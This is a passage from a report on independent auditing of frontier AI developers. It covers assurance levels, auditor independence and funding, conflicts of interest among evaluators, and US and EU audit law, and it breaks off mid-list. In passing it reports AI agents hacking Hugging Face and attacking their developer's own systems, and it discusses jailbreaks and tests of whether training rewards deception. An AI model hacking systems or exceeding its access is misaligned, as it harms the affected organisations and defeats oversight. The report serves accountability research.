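| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; chains of thought; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; some attacks on safeguards; a few interviews | Most of what the company says | Possible now |
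| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; computing records; safety documents; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; stronger attacks; checking that the tested model is the one in use | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision | Continuous monitoring; reviewing big decisions as they happen; accounting for computing use | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
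| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and physical sites | Surprise inspections; hardware checks; several separate audit teams | That nobody has found an unknown way around the checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers.

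### One claim at all four levels

Suppose a developer announces that its safeguards "block help with biological weapons". The company and its results are invented, but the checks follow the paper's description of each level.

The auditor first has to make the claim specific enough to test. The developer agrees to defend the more specific claim that, in every product it offers, its filters stop at least 99% of requests for dangerous biological help, including requests that use known jailbreaks.

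**AAL-1.** The auditor has three weeks and sends 1,000 test requests that the developer has never seen. The filters stop 997. If the true failure rate were 1%, three or fewer failures would occur only about 1% of the time, so the result supports the claim for requests of this kind. With the filters off, the model gives useful answers to many of the same questions, which shows that the filters make a difference.

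But the auditor has accepted the developer's word that this is the version on sale and that the list of products is complete. The developer may have forgotten a version with weaker filters that it made for drug companies. Three weeks may also be too short to find the attacks that a determined expert would find.

**AAL-2.** The auditor now has several months. Biosecurity specialists attack the filters, and the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests. It finds that the developer's published score left out a batch of tests in which the filters did badly. It also finds the drug companies' version in the release records.

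The auditor compares answers from the audited model and the public one to check that they are the same model. This may not be enough, because the claim being audited is about the filters, and researchers have done little work on whether such a comparison would reveal a change to them. The auditor could also miss a secret version that appears in none of the sampled records.

At **AAL-3**, the auditor stays for years and can examine anything. When the developer loosens a filter because it has been annoying biology students, automatic monitoring alerts the auditor. The auditor then withdraws its conclusion until it has repeated the tests.

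The auditor also checks what the developer's computers have been doing. Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips and can explain 97% of the hours they ran. The other 3% is equivalent to 3,000 chips running all year. The auditor can rule out a secret training run bigger than that, but a short run to strip the safeguards from an existing model would easily fit within the unexplained hours. A developer could also deceive the auditor by tampering with the monitoring.

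At **AAL-4**, the auditor assumes that the developer is trying to cheat. Hardware checks and tamper-evident records are meant to expose even small secret runs. Separate teams make surprise visits, and employees can earn a reward for reporting hidden computing. A method of cheating that nobody had thought of could still succeed. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might one day need audits like this to verify an agreement on AI safety.

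Higher levels mostly give better protection against mistakes and lies about what the company has built and done. They help much less with ignorance that everyone shares. If the experts have misjudged what a real attacker would ask, an AAL-4 auditor could establish with great confidence that the filters pass a test that doesn't reflect real attacks.

### From the contract to the expiry date

An audit begins with a contract that sets out its scope, its aims and who is responsible for what. The auditor chooses its own methods. Ideally, it records its questions and pass marks before it sees any results, so it can't adjust them to suit the findings. It must also be free to widen the audit if it finds something unexpected.

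The auditor then gathers evidence through tests, documents and interviews. The developer should agree not to look at the test questions or train on them, and the auditor can plant distinctive text among the questions to detect later whether the developer trained on them. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

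Next, the company sees the draft findings and can ask the auditor to correct factual errors. Suppose the auditor writes in the draft AAL-2 report that the filters missed 12 dangerous requests. The company shows that three were ordinary school biology questions, and the auditor changes the number to nine. The company also asks the auditor to leave out the other nine because it has since fixed the problem. The auditor reports the fix but keeps the finding. An arbitrator can settle disputes the two sides can't resolve.

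The final report gives the audit's scope, the assurance level, and the conclusions with the reasons for them. It also lists recommendations for improvement and anything the auditor could not examine. The board and senior executives receive the whole report. The public may get only a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

An audit's conclusion remains valid only while the facts behind it stay the same. If each weekly update had a 5% chance of changing the safeguards enough to matter, the chance that a report was still accurate after 26 weeks would be about 26% (0.95²⁶). Brundage and colleagues would therefore review slow-changing areas such as governance once or twice a year, with extra reviews after releases and serious incidents, and monitor fast-changing ones such as filter settings continuously. A significant change would automatically downgrade the audit's conclusion.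 There is not yet agreement on how big a change must be to count as significant.

### Checking a company against its own rules

In a compliance review, an auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own published safety policy. For example, the policy might require specialists to test the biological safeguards before every release and a named executive to then approve the results. The auditor picks several releases and compares the test dates with the approval dates. It also reads the release checklists and records of staff concerns, then asks the staff what happened. If the executive approved a release two days before the tests finished, the company broke its own rule, even if the model turned out to be safe.

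This kind of review is useful because it doesn't require agreement about how safe a model should be. An AAL-2 auditor could confirm that a company followed its release procedure for a particular model. An AAL-1 auditor would mostly see the written policy and could easily miss differences between it and what people do.

A company can pass an audit against its own policy even if the policy is bad. Brundage and colleagues found that developers often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk. A developer can also change a rule it no longer wants to follow, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause. An auditor should therefore report significant policy changes as well as breaches, and judge the policy against good practice elsewhere.

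### Outside checks at the end of 2025, and what has changed

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment of frontier AI as it stood in December 2025, under seven headings. Where they found no published evidence, they relied on their own experience. The last column of the table is based on developments described in earlier sections.

| | End of 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Sparse and inconsistent | Apollo Research and Transluce can publish the limits of their work at OpenAI |
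| Access | Mostly the same as a customer's | METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have seen some internal models or records |
| Rigour | Uneven, with tests often squeezed into days or weeks | Some longer projects, such as the five months AISI spent building Zero Energy |
| Standardisation | Mostly confidential contracts, negotiated case by case | Several evaluators use the AEF-1 standard, and OpenAI has published protocols for its pilot |
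| Continuous monitoring | One-off snapshots | METR can sample checkpoints from a training run, but the pilots are still temporary |
| Scope | Mostly models, seldom companies | METR has assessed whole companies' use and monitoring of AI |
| Scale and independence | Voluntary, with few developers taking part | Evaluators still depend on developers for access |

Some of the obstacles in 2025 were mundane. Without warning, developers updated models in the middle of a test, limited how many questions testers could send, or switched to a weaker model when their servers were busy. A tester could publish a result without knowing which model had produced it. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release and no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

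Access and scope have changed the most since then. The OpenAI pilot has several features of an AAL-2 audit, such as months of work on site and a review of the company's own tests. But an AAL-2 audit also needs a lead auditor to combine the findings and take responsibility for one conclusion.

### How developers would design it

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, published a narrower design in August 2025 that explicitly excludes auditing and regulatory compliance. It describes five methods that outsiders can use, besides lending developers their expertise. Each method has a different weakness.

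| Method | What the outsider does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Reruns the developer's tests | A badly designed test |
| Methodology review | Asks whether the tests measure the real danger | Mistakes made in running them |
| Holistic review | Checks the argument that leads from the results to the decision | Differences between the documents and what staff do |
| Open-ended assessment | Designs and runs new tests | Dangers outside the assessor's expertise |
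| Adversarial testing | Tries to break the safeguards | Attacks that the testers didn't think of |

This is a useful guide to choosing tests. In the biological weapons example, methodology reviewers could check whether the questions measure the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. A higher assurance level does little to help if neither the company nor its auditors know which of these the questions measure.

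The two designs differ most on access. The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", and developers would decide when to bring them in. That limits leaks, but an assessor who sees only what one test requires is unlikely to discover the drug companies' version. The Forum also accepts open-ended assessments by a developer's own staff if they are independent enough of the team whose work they examine. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal teams independent enough to provide credible assurance.

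OpenAI's guidance of September 2026 goes further than the Forum's. According to Constantin, OpenAI asks outsiders to assess safety cases for training, internal use and public release, with several assessors taking different parts. They would check whether the training methods reward deception, and whether the safeguards resist jailbreaks and stop the model helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They would also test how agents behave around access controls in realistic conditions. This covers much of an AAL-2 audit, including a kind of compliance review, but assessors still start from the developer's safety case, so somebody else has to notice if it leaves out a model.

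*Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 paper by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, studied audits in nine industries and proposed dividing the work between government and private auditors. Public bodies would run the most sensitive tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private firms, supervised by public bodies, would review governance and security and run black-box tests. A large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this.

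In the example, a government institute would test the model with its filters off while a private firm checked the release records. Fewer people would then have access to the most dangerous material. But Stein and colleagues looked at who audits each industry and did not measure how well the audits work, so their comparison can't show that this division would catch more problems. Someone would also have to combine the two auditors' findings, or the errors that come from examining one part at a time would return.

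### Auditing without an agreed standard

Frontier AI still has no equivalent of accounting rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The company was then still working on a framework for them.

Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors can begin with existing laws, international standards, industry practice and companies' own commitments, and ask experts to fill the gaps. That is enough for many specific questions, such as whether the product on sale uses the same filters that passed the test. But stopping 99% of dangerous requests might be excellent or far too little, depending on how many people try and what one success could lead to. An auditor can verify the 99%, but can't settle whether it is safe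 enough until a government sets an acceptable level of risk.

Once a standard exists, companies may do only what is needed to pass. Inspectors of financial auditors have repeatedly criticised work that follows the checklist and risks missing the larger problem. Brundage and colleagues would therefore set fixed goals for an audit but leave the methods flexible, and keep some open-ended attacks that the company can't prepare for. They admit that too much flexibility lets companies seek out a lenient auditor. One way to measure this problem would be to give two auditors the same evidence and compare their conclusions.

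### Cost and leaks

The fees are small for companies that spend billions of dollars a year, though they could deter a start-up. The shortage of specialists is a more serious limit. Suppose an AAL-3 audit costs $5 million a year, all spent on specialists' salaries of $250,000 each. The audit would employ 20 people, so auditing six developers would take 120 of the few hundred specialists who work outside the companies.

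Brundage and colleagues suggest automating some of the work, training academics, and combining large professional firms with specialist evaluators. They think these measures could make the lower levels widely available. They are less confident that costs at the higher levels will fall, because more dangerous models may justify more thorough checks.

Deeper audits also give more people access to secrets, and an auditor with several clients could pass one company's methods to another. Companies considering a merger face a similar problem and often use "clean teams", whose members see the other company's confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could adopt the same practice, under contracts with penalties for leaks. Brundage and colleagues also suggest dividing the most sensitive information among different auditors. That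 would limit the damage from any one leak, but the lead auditor would find it harder to see how the parts fit together.

### False comfort

Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its assurance level, its exclusions and the conditions under which it expires, to narrow the gap between what auditors promise and what the public expects. In their suitably modest sample conclusion for AAL-1, the auditor reports only that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. A company could easily shorten that to "independently audited" in its advertising.

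Calling AAL-1 work an audit adds to the risk. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not consider it thorough enough for that name. They include it because it still provides better evidence than self-assessment alone, which is a good reason to do the work but a weaker reason to call it an audit. The term "limited review" would be harder to misread.

AAL-1 and AAL-2, the levels within reach in 2026, also depend on the company being broadly honest. They can expose carelessness, exaggeration and some selective reporting, but they aren't designed to catch determined deception. Anyone who suspects a developer of lying would need an audit that reaches at least AAL-3, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered that level very difficult to achieve.

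## Who pays the auditor, and whether the auditor can be independent

At every assurance level, readers have to trust the auditor as well as the evidence. Under the auditee-pays model, which is normal in accounting, the audited company chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. This gives auditors a reason to please the company, which can affect their work even if they never lie.

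### How a fee can change the findings

Suppose an audit firm makes $100,000 a year in profit from one AI developer. After a favourable report, the developer has a 90% chance of hiring the firm again the next year. After a harsh report, the chance drops to 50% for the next renewal and then returns to 90%. A developer that leaves never comes back. The firm can expect nine more audits if it is always lenient, but only five if it writes one harsh report now, so the harsh report costs it $400,000 in expected profit. If an overly lenient report had a 10% chance of being discovered, discovery would have to cost the firm more than $4 million for an honest, harsh report to be more profitable.

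Few auditors would make this calculation, but they make many judgement calls. An auditor testing filters meant to block help with biological weapons has to decide whether a vague answer about growing bacteria counts as a dangerous failure. An auditor who gives the client the benefit of the doubt a dozen times can reach a much more favourable conclusion without writing anything false. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

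The company also chooses its auditor. If three firms honestly disagree about how strict to be, the company can hire the most lenient one, and the stricter firms will lose business without any firm changing its view.

Credit ratings also provide some evidence that an assessor's judgment can depend on who pays. Duflo and colleagues describe a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

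### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

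The audit system still worked badly. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors probably reported measurements they had not taken.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They left 240 under the old system and changed the rules for the other 233, which they had chosen at random:

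1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to re-check 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

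The researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. Under that system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Such false reports were 80% less likely under the new rules, which implies a rate of about 6%.

The factories also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. An accurate report could lead the regulator to close a plant or cut off its electricity.

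Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firms reported more truthfully when somebody else chose and paid them and might check their work, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones can't explain the whole improvement.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the parts support each other, since higher pay alone would not stop a factory from bribing its auditor, and re-checks alone would leave auditors wanting a reputation for leniency. The old system already had certification and a limit on how long an auditor could stay, so those two safeguards were not enough.

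The payment rules are easier to apply to AI audits than the re-checks are. An engineer can measure the same gas at the same chimney ten days later, but an AI developer may have changed its model by then, and two experts may disagree about what a result means. Gujarat's factories were also legally required to submit an audit, whereas in most places an AI developer could refuse to take part if it disliked its assigned auditor.

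### Enron, Wirecard and the limits of reform

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act set up a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. It also restricts the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit. A committee of the board, instead of managers, must now hire the auditor, but the company still pays the auditor's fees. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted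 reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist. The audit firm EY had approved its financial statements for years. The case shows that a large, experienced auditor can fail to establish whether a client's money is in the bank, which is a much simpler question than whether an AI model is safe. It is not a test of the American reforms, because they mostly did not apply to Wirecard.

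### Six ways to pay for an AI audit

The Gujarat experiment suggests considering who selects the auditor, who can dismiss it and what happens after a bad report, as well as who pays. The table describes how each arrangement would usually work for AI.

| Who pays | Who selects the auditor | Who can dismiss it | After a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer can hire someone milder |
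| A pooled fund that developers pay into | The fund's managers | The fund's managers | The auditor keeps its fee, but the developer may leave the fund |
| A compulsory levy on developers | A public body | The public body | The developer must keep paying |
| Government, from general taxes | A government agency | The agency, or politicians who cut its budget | The auditor loses no client, but may face political pressure |
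| Charities | Usually the evaluator volunteers and the developer accepts | Donors can stop paying; the developer can end access | Funding may continue without access |
| An insurer | The insurer | The insurer | The developer pays more or loses its cover |

Under all six arrangements, the developer can also dismiss an auditor by refusing access, unless a law requires the developer to grant it.

Koivula and Tlaie's common fund comes closest to Gujarat's payment rules. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and the public, and would decide which assessors qualify. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, convene the first members and provide the initial funding. That might get the fund started quickly, but it would give developers an early say in the rules.

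Even the smallest contribution to the fund that Koivula and Tlaie expect from a leading developer would pay for several AAL-2 audits. A levy could raise the same amount and would keep raising it after a bad report. That makes a levy the better design, although, unlike the fund, it needs a law.

After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into today's TÜV testing organisations. An insurer wants an accurate audit because it loses money if it underestimates a risk, but it has no direct stake in losses above the policy limit. An insurer that would pay at most $500 million towards a $100 billion catastrophe has only 0.5% of the harm at stake. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI's global risks are harder to insure than car accidents, and want liability laws that make developers pay for more of the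 damage.

### What the evaluators accept and refuse

METR relies on donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. The rule on employees is stricter than it used to be. METR's head, Barnes, once wrote that it was open to gifts from developers' employees if none came from senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding.

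METR does accept free use of developers' models. When it investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 of free credits in six days on site, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Credits spent examining the company's own records cover a cost of the investigation and do not enrich METR. Free access for METR's other research and engineering is more of a gift, because METR would otherwise have to pay for it and the company can withdraw it.

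Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks to be paid. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve a fair market fee until the field develops something better. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from work on that company. These rules prevent the crudest kinds of influence, but even with a fixed fee, Apollo has a financial interest in being hired again.

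Transluce, one of the three best-known evaluators in OpenAI's pilot, takes no fee for its work there. The three follow different rules about money, but all of them need OpenAI's permission to work there again.

### The criticism of 2026

The evaluators' independence became a public issue in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators "such as METR" in every frontier developer and compared them to bank supervisors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, while Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. METR also has only about 35 employees, compared with Anthropic's thousands.

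Gyges's most serious charge is that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

METR has indirect financial links to Anthropic through its funders. Coefficient Giving's main funders invested in Anthropic, and Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the organisation that METR grew out of, and more recently funded a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant this money for METR but admits to having no proof. METR also accepts grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor was an early investor in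 Anthropic. A rule against accepting money from developers' employees would still allow funding from investors like these.

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR.

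Bak-Coleman also found people moving between evaluators. A METR board member, who was once its chief operating officer, had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Such overlaps weaken the case for hiring several evaluators to check one another, because people at one may be friends with people at another.

Many of these organisations also grew with money from effective altruism. The Trump administration's complaint about AI "doom" and Gyges's fear that METR will go easy on Anthropic concern opposite biases, but an evaluator could have both. It might overestimate the risk from AI in general and still be too trusting of a company whose staff share its worries.

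### Gaps in the evaluators' own rules

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looked for conflicts of interest that the checklist in the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard would miss.

The checklist has a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the company or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month can truthfully answer no. One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic, published shortly before the company's stock-market listing, was discussing a job with Anthropic. A former OpenAI employee contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. A co-author of a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o had consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor to that model's system card.

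Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosures for the job talks, so METR appears to have told readers more than the checklist required. The three cases show that readers depend on evaluators to volunteer such facts, though none shows that anybody changed a finding.

AEF-1 also doesn't expressly prohibit a developer's competitor from controlling an evaluator, though evaluators must disclose any shares a competitor holds in them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. If Anthropic still owns the stake, it partly owns a company that assesses its competitor. Bak-Coleman has no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The standard has other gaps concerning relatives and friends, donors' stakes in AI companies, and evaluators' hopes of being invited back.

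Some evaluators also sell other services, as Arthur Andersen did. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. A large consultancy can pass Anthropic's test of financial independence and still want to sell its clients help with using AI. Booz Allen, a defence contractor that evaluates AI for its clients, has the same commercial interest. These firms have fewer social ties to AI developers than METR has, but more commercial ones.

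### What METR admits

The clearest evidence that dependence affects outside evaluations comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. METR wrote that it relies on strong relationships with developers and that this influenced its work. It let the four participating companies withdraw silently before they approved any of their confidential information for publication. It objected to redactions only when it thought they were fairly important. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor very relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

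METR was just as frank about the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI set the dates METR could examine, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and it acknowledges that this concern affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

None of the companies paid METR for this work. An evaluator that refuses fees doesn't risk losing income after a bad report, but it still risks losing access. METR deserves credit for admitting something that critics would have struggled to establish from outside. It stands by the conclusions of both reports and notes that the companies could not veto publication of the *Frontier Risk Report*, although some earlier agreements had allowed such vetoes.

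### How the evaluators reply

METR's main response to concerns about its funding is that it takes no money from developers. A spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation had ended. That answers the simplest version of the complaint, but leaves open whether he was already discussing the post while the investigation was under way.

AI companies and safety officials also argue, correctly, that the field has always been small and that people from leading developers are well qualified to evaluate models. Excluding everyone who has worked at a developer or has friends there would leave very few evaluators. This explains why the conflicts of interest exist but doesn't make them harmless, and well-qualified auditors can still fail, as Wirecard's did.

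An older METR statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, explains that METR had not meant to claim to audit anyone or provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". On that view, much of Gyges's criticism applies more to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors than to METR's work. That defence has weakened since October, when Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access as part of its promise of stronger independent assessment.

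### Disclosure, cooling-off periods and rotation

Better disclosure is the cheapest remedy. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant, and Bak-Coleman notes that similar time limits are standard elsewhere. Former OpenAI staff could still evaluate OpenAI under such a rule, but readers would know about the connection. The research group Epoch AI already lists its paid projects in *Support us*, including work for xAI and Anthropic. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public. The fee would be small relative to the doubt the review might remove.

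Some conflicts are serious enough that evaluators should step aside. Two American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator who is discussing a job with a developer could similarly answer colleagues' technical questions but have no part in the conclusions. Former employees who still own shares should also step aside. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many can't sell their shares for some time after they leave.

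A cooling-off period would reduce the temptation to impress a future employer, but it would also make evaluators' jobs less attractive. Barnes writes that AI companies' soaring pay already makes it harder for METR to recruit. A year's delay might be reasonable for people who lead an assessment, but a ban covering everyone who took part could leave evaluation organisations with too few people to hire.

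Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to move to a different company after a set period, as auditors of listed British companies must. A new team has less loyalty to the company and may notice what the old one missed. But it has to learn the company's systems from scratch, which is expensive when so few people can do the work. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, so rotation probably helps most when someone other than the company chooses the replacement.

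The re-checks in Gujarat suggest a remedy that depends less on judging evaluators' motives, which is to let a second team examine the same evidence so that a lenient evaluator risks exposure. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and that people should not have to rely on experts' unexplained judgement. Publishing more evidence would let other researchers test that judgement, but the developer often decides how much anyone can publish. For the Hugging Face report, OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations of the reasoning of OpenAI's agents, from about 1,300 transcripts.

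## Laws, voluntary agreements and the licensing of auditors

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires an AI developer to hire an outside auditor, though Illinois will require it from 2028. Until then, the strongest duty comes from a voluntary European code, which has two exceptions. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors much sooner, but the promise is unenforceable.

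### What binds developers

The state laws apply their heaviest duties to "large frontier developers", companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Illinois row below follows the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three states, confirms that neither California nor New York requires an audit.

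| Rule | Who is covered | Outside check | Who may do it | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Outside evaluation, for signatories of the code, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators whom the developer chooses | Summaries, where needed to manage the risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
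| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | None | – | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | None | – | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Large frontier developers | Annual audit | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

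California requires large developers to describe any third-party evaluations when they release a model, as Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* explains. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

The fines differ far more than the duties. A developer with $20 billion in annual sales could owe up to $600 million in Europe, 200 times the maximum for a repeat violation in Illinois. Only each state's attorney general can seek these fines in the three states. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois acts expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California lets employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

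### Europe's code and its two exceptions

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but lets developers do this themselves. The duty to bring in outsiders comes from the code of practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way.

A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. It can skip the independent tests if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that has already passed the signatory's risk assessment. It can also skip them if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a proper search. A signatory that uses this second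 exception must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

Both exceptions are sensible in principle, because minor updates don't all need a full outside evaluation and a company may find that no evaluator is available. But the developer makes the first judgement that its new model is as safe as the old one, and an outsider would want to check that kind of claim. Specialists are also so scarce that a company could fail to find an evaluator because it offered poor terms, and still qualify for the exception.

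The European Commission has a stronger power that doesn't depend on the code. If the information from a developer is inadequate, the Commission can evaluate the model itself and appoint independent experts to help. None of the three American laws lets the state choose the evaluator. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including by fines, began in August 2026.

### The Illinois audit

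Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. It compares the act's audits with those the EU already requires of large online platforms.

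Each large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets danger thresholds, protects its models' weights and manages the risks of models it uses internally. Once a year, an auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any significant departures, and assesses whether senior staff have enough authority to enforce the rules. The lead auditor signs a report listing everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they had. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

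According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audits confirm that companies comply "with their own standards", however lax those are. But the act makes it harder for developers to drop a commitment quietly, because they must publish any material change to their framework, with their reasons, within 30 days.

The audit covers only the act's section on frameworks, model reports and honest statements, which is narrower than some summaries suggest. The duties to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor could give a clean report to a company that had hidden a serious incident.

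Auditors get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The act doesn't expressly let them test the models. The developer may require them to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. It may also redact the published report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The copy it must send to the attorney general is also redacted.

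The maximum fine for a first missed audit is about the price of an audit, which Brundage and colleagues estimated at $1 million or more for a moderately thorough one. The fine for a second missed audit could reach $3 million. These sums matter little to companies of this size, which probably have more to fear from the publicity. A bad report does not stop a release, but the attorney general could use it to seek a fine against the developer for breaking its own framework.

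If Congress sets a federal standard, developers may follow it instead of the act, but only if it requires outside audits at least as strict as those in Illinois. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the equivalent clauses in the California and New York laws have no such condition.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They agreed to four layers of control, described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

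1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
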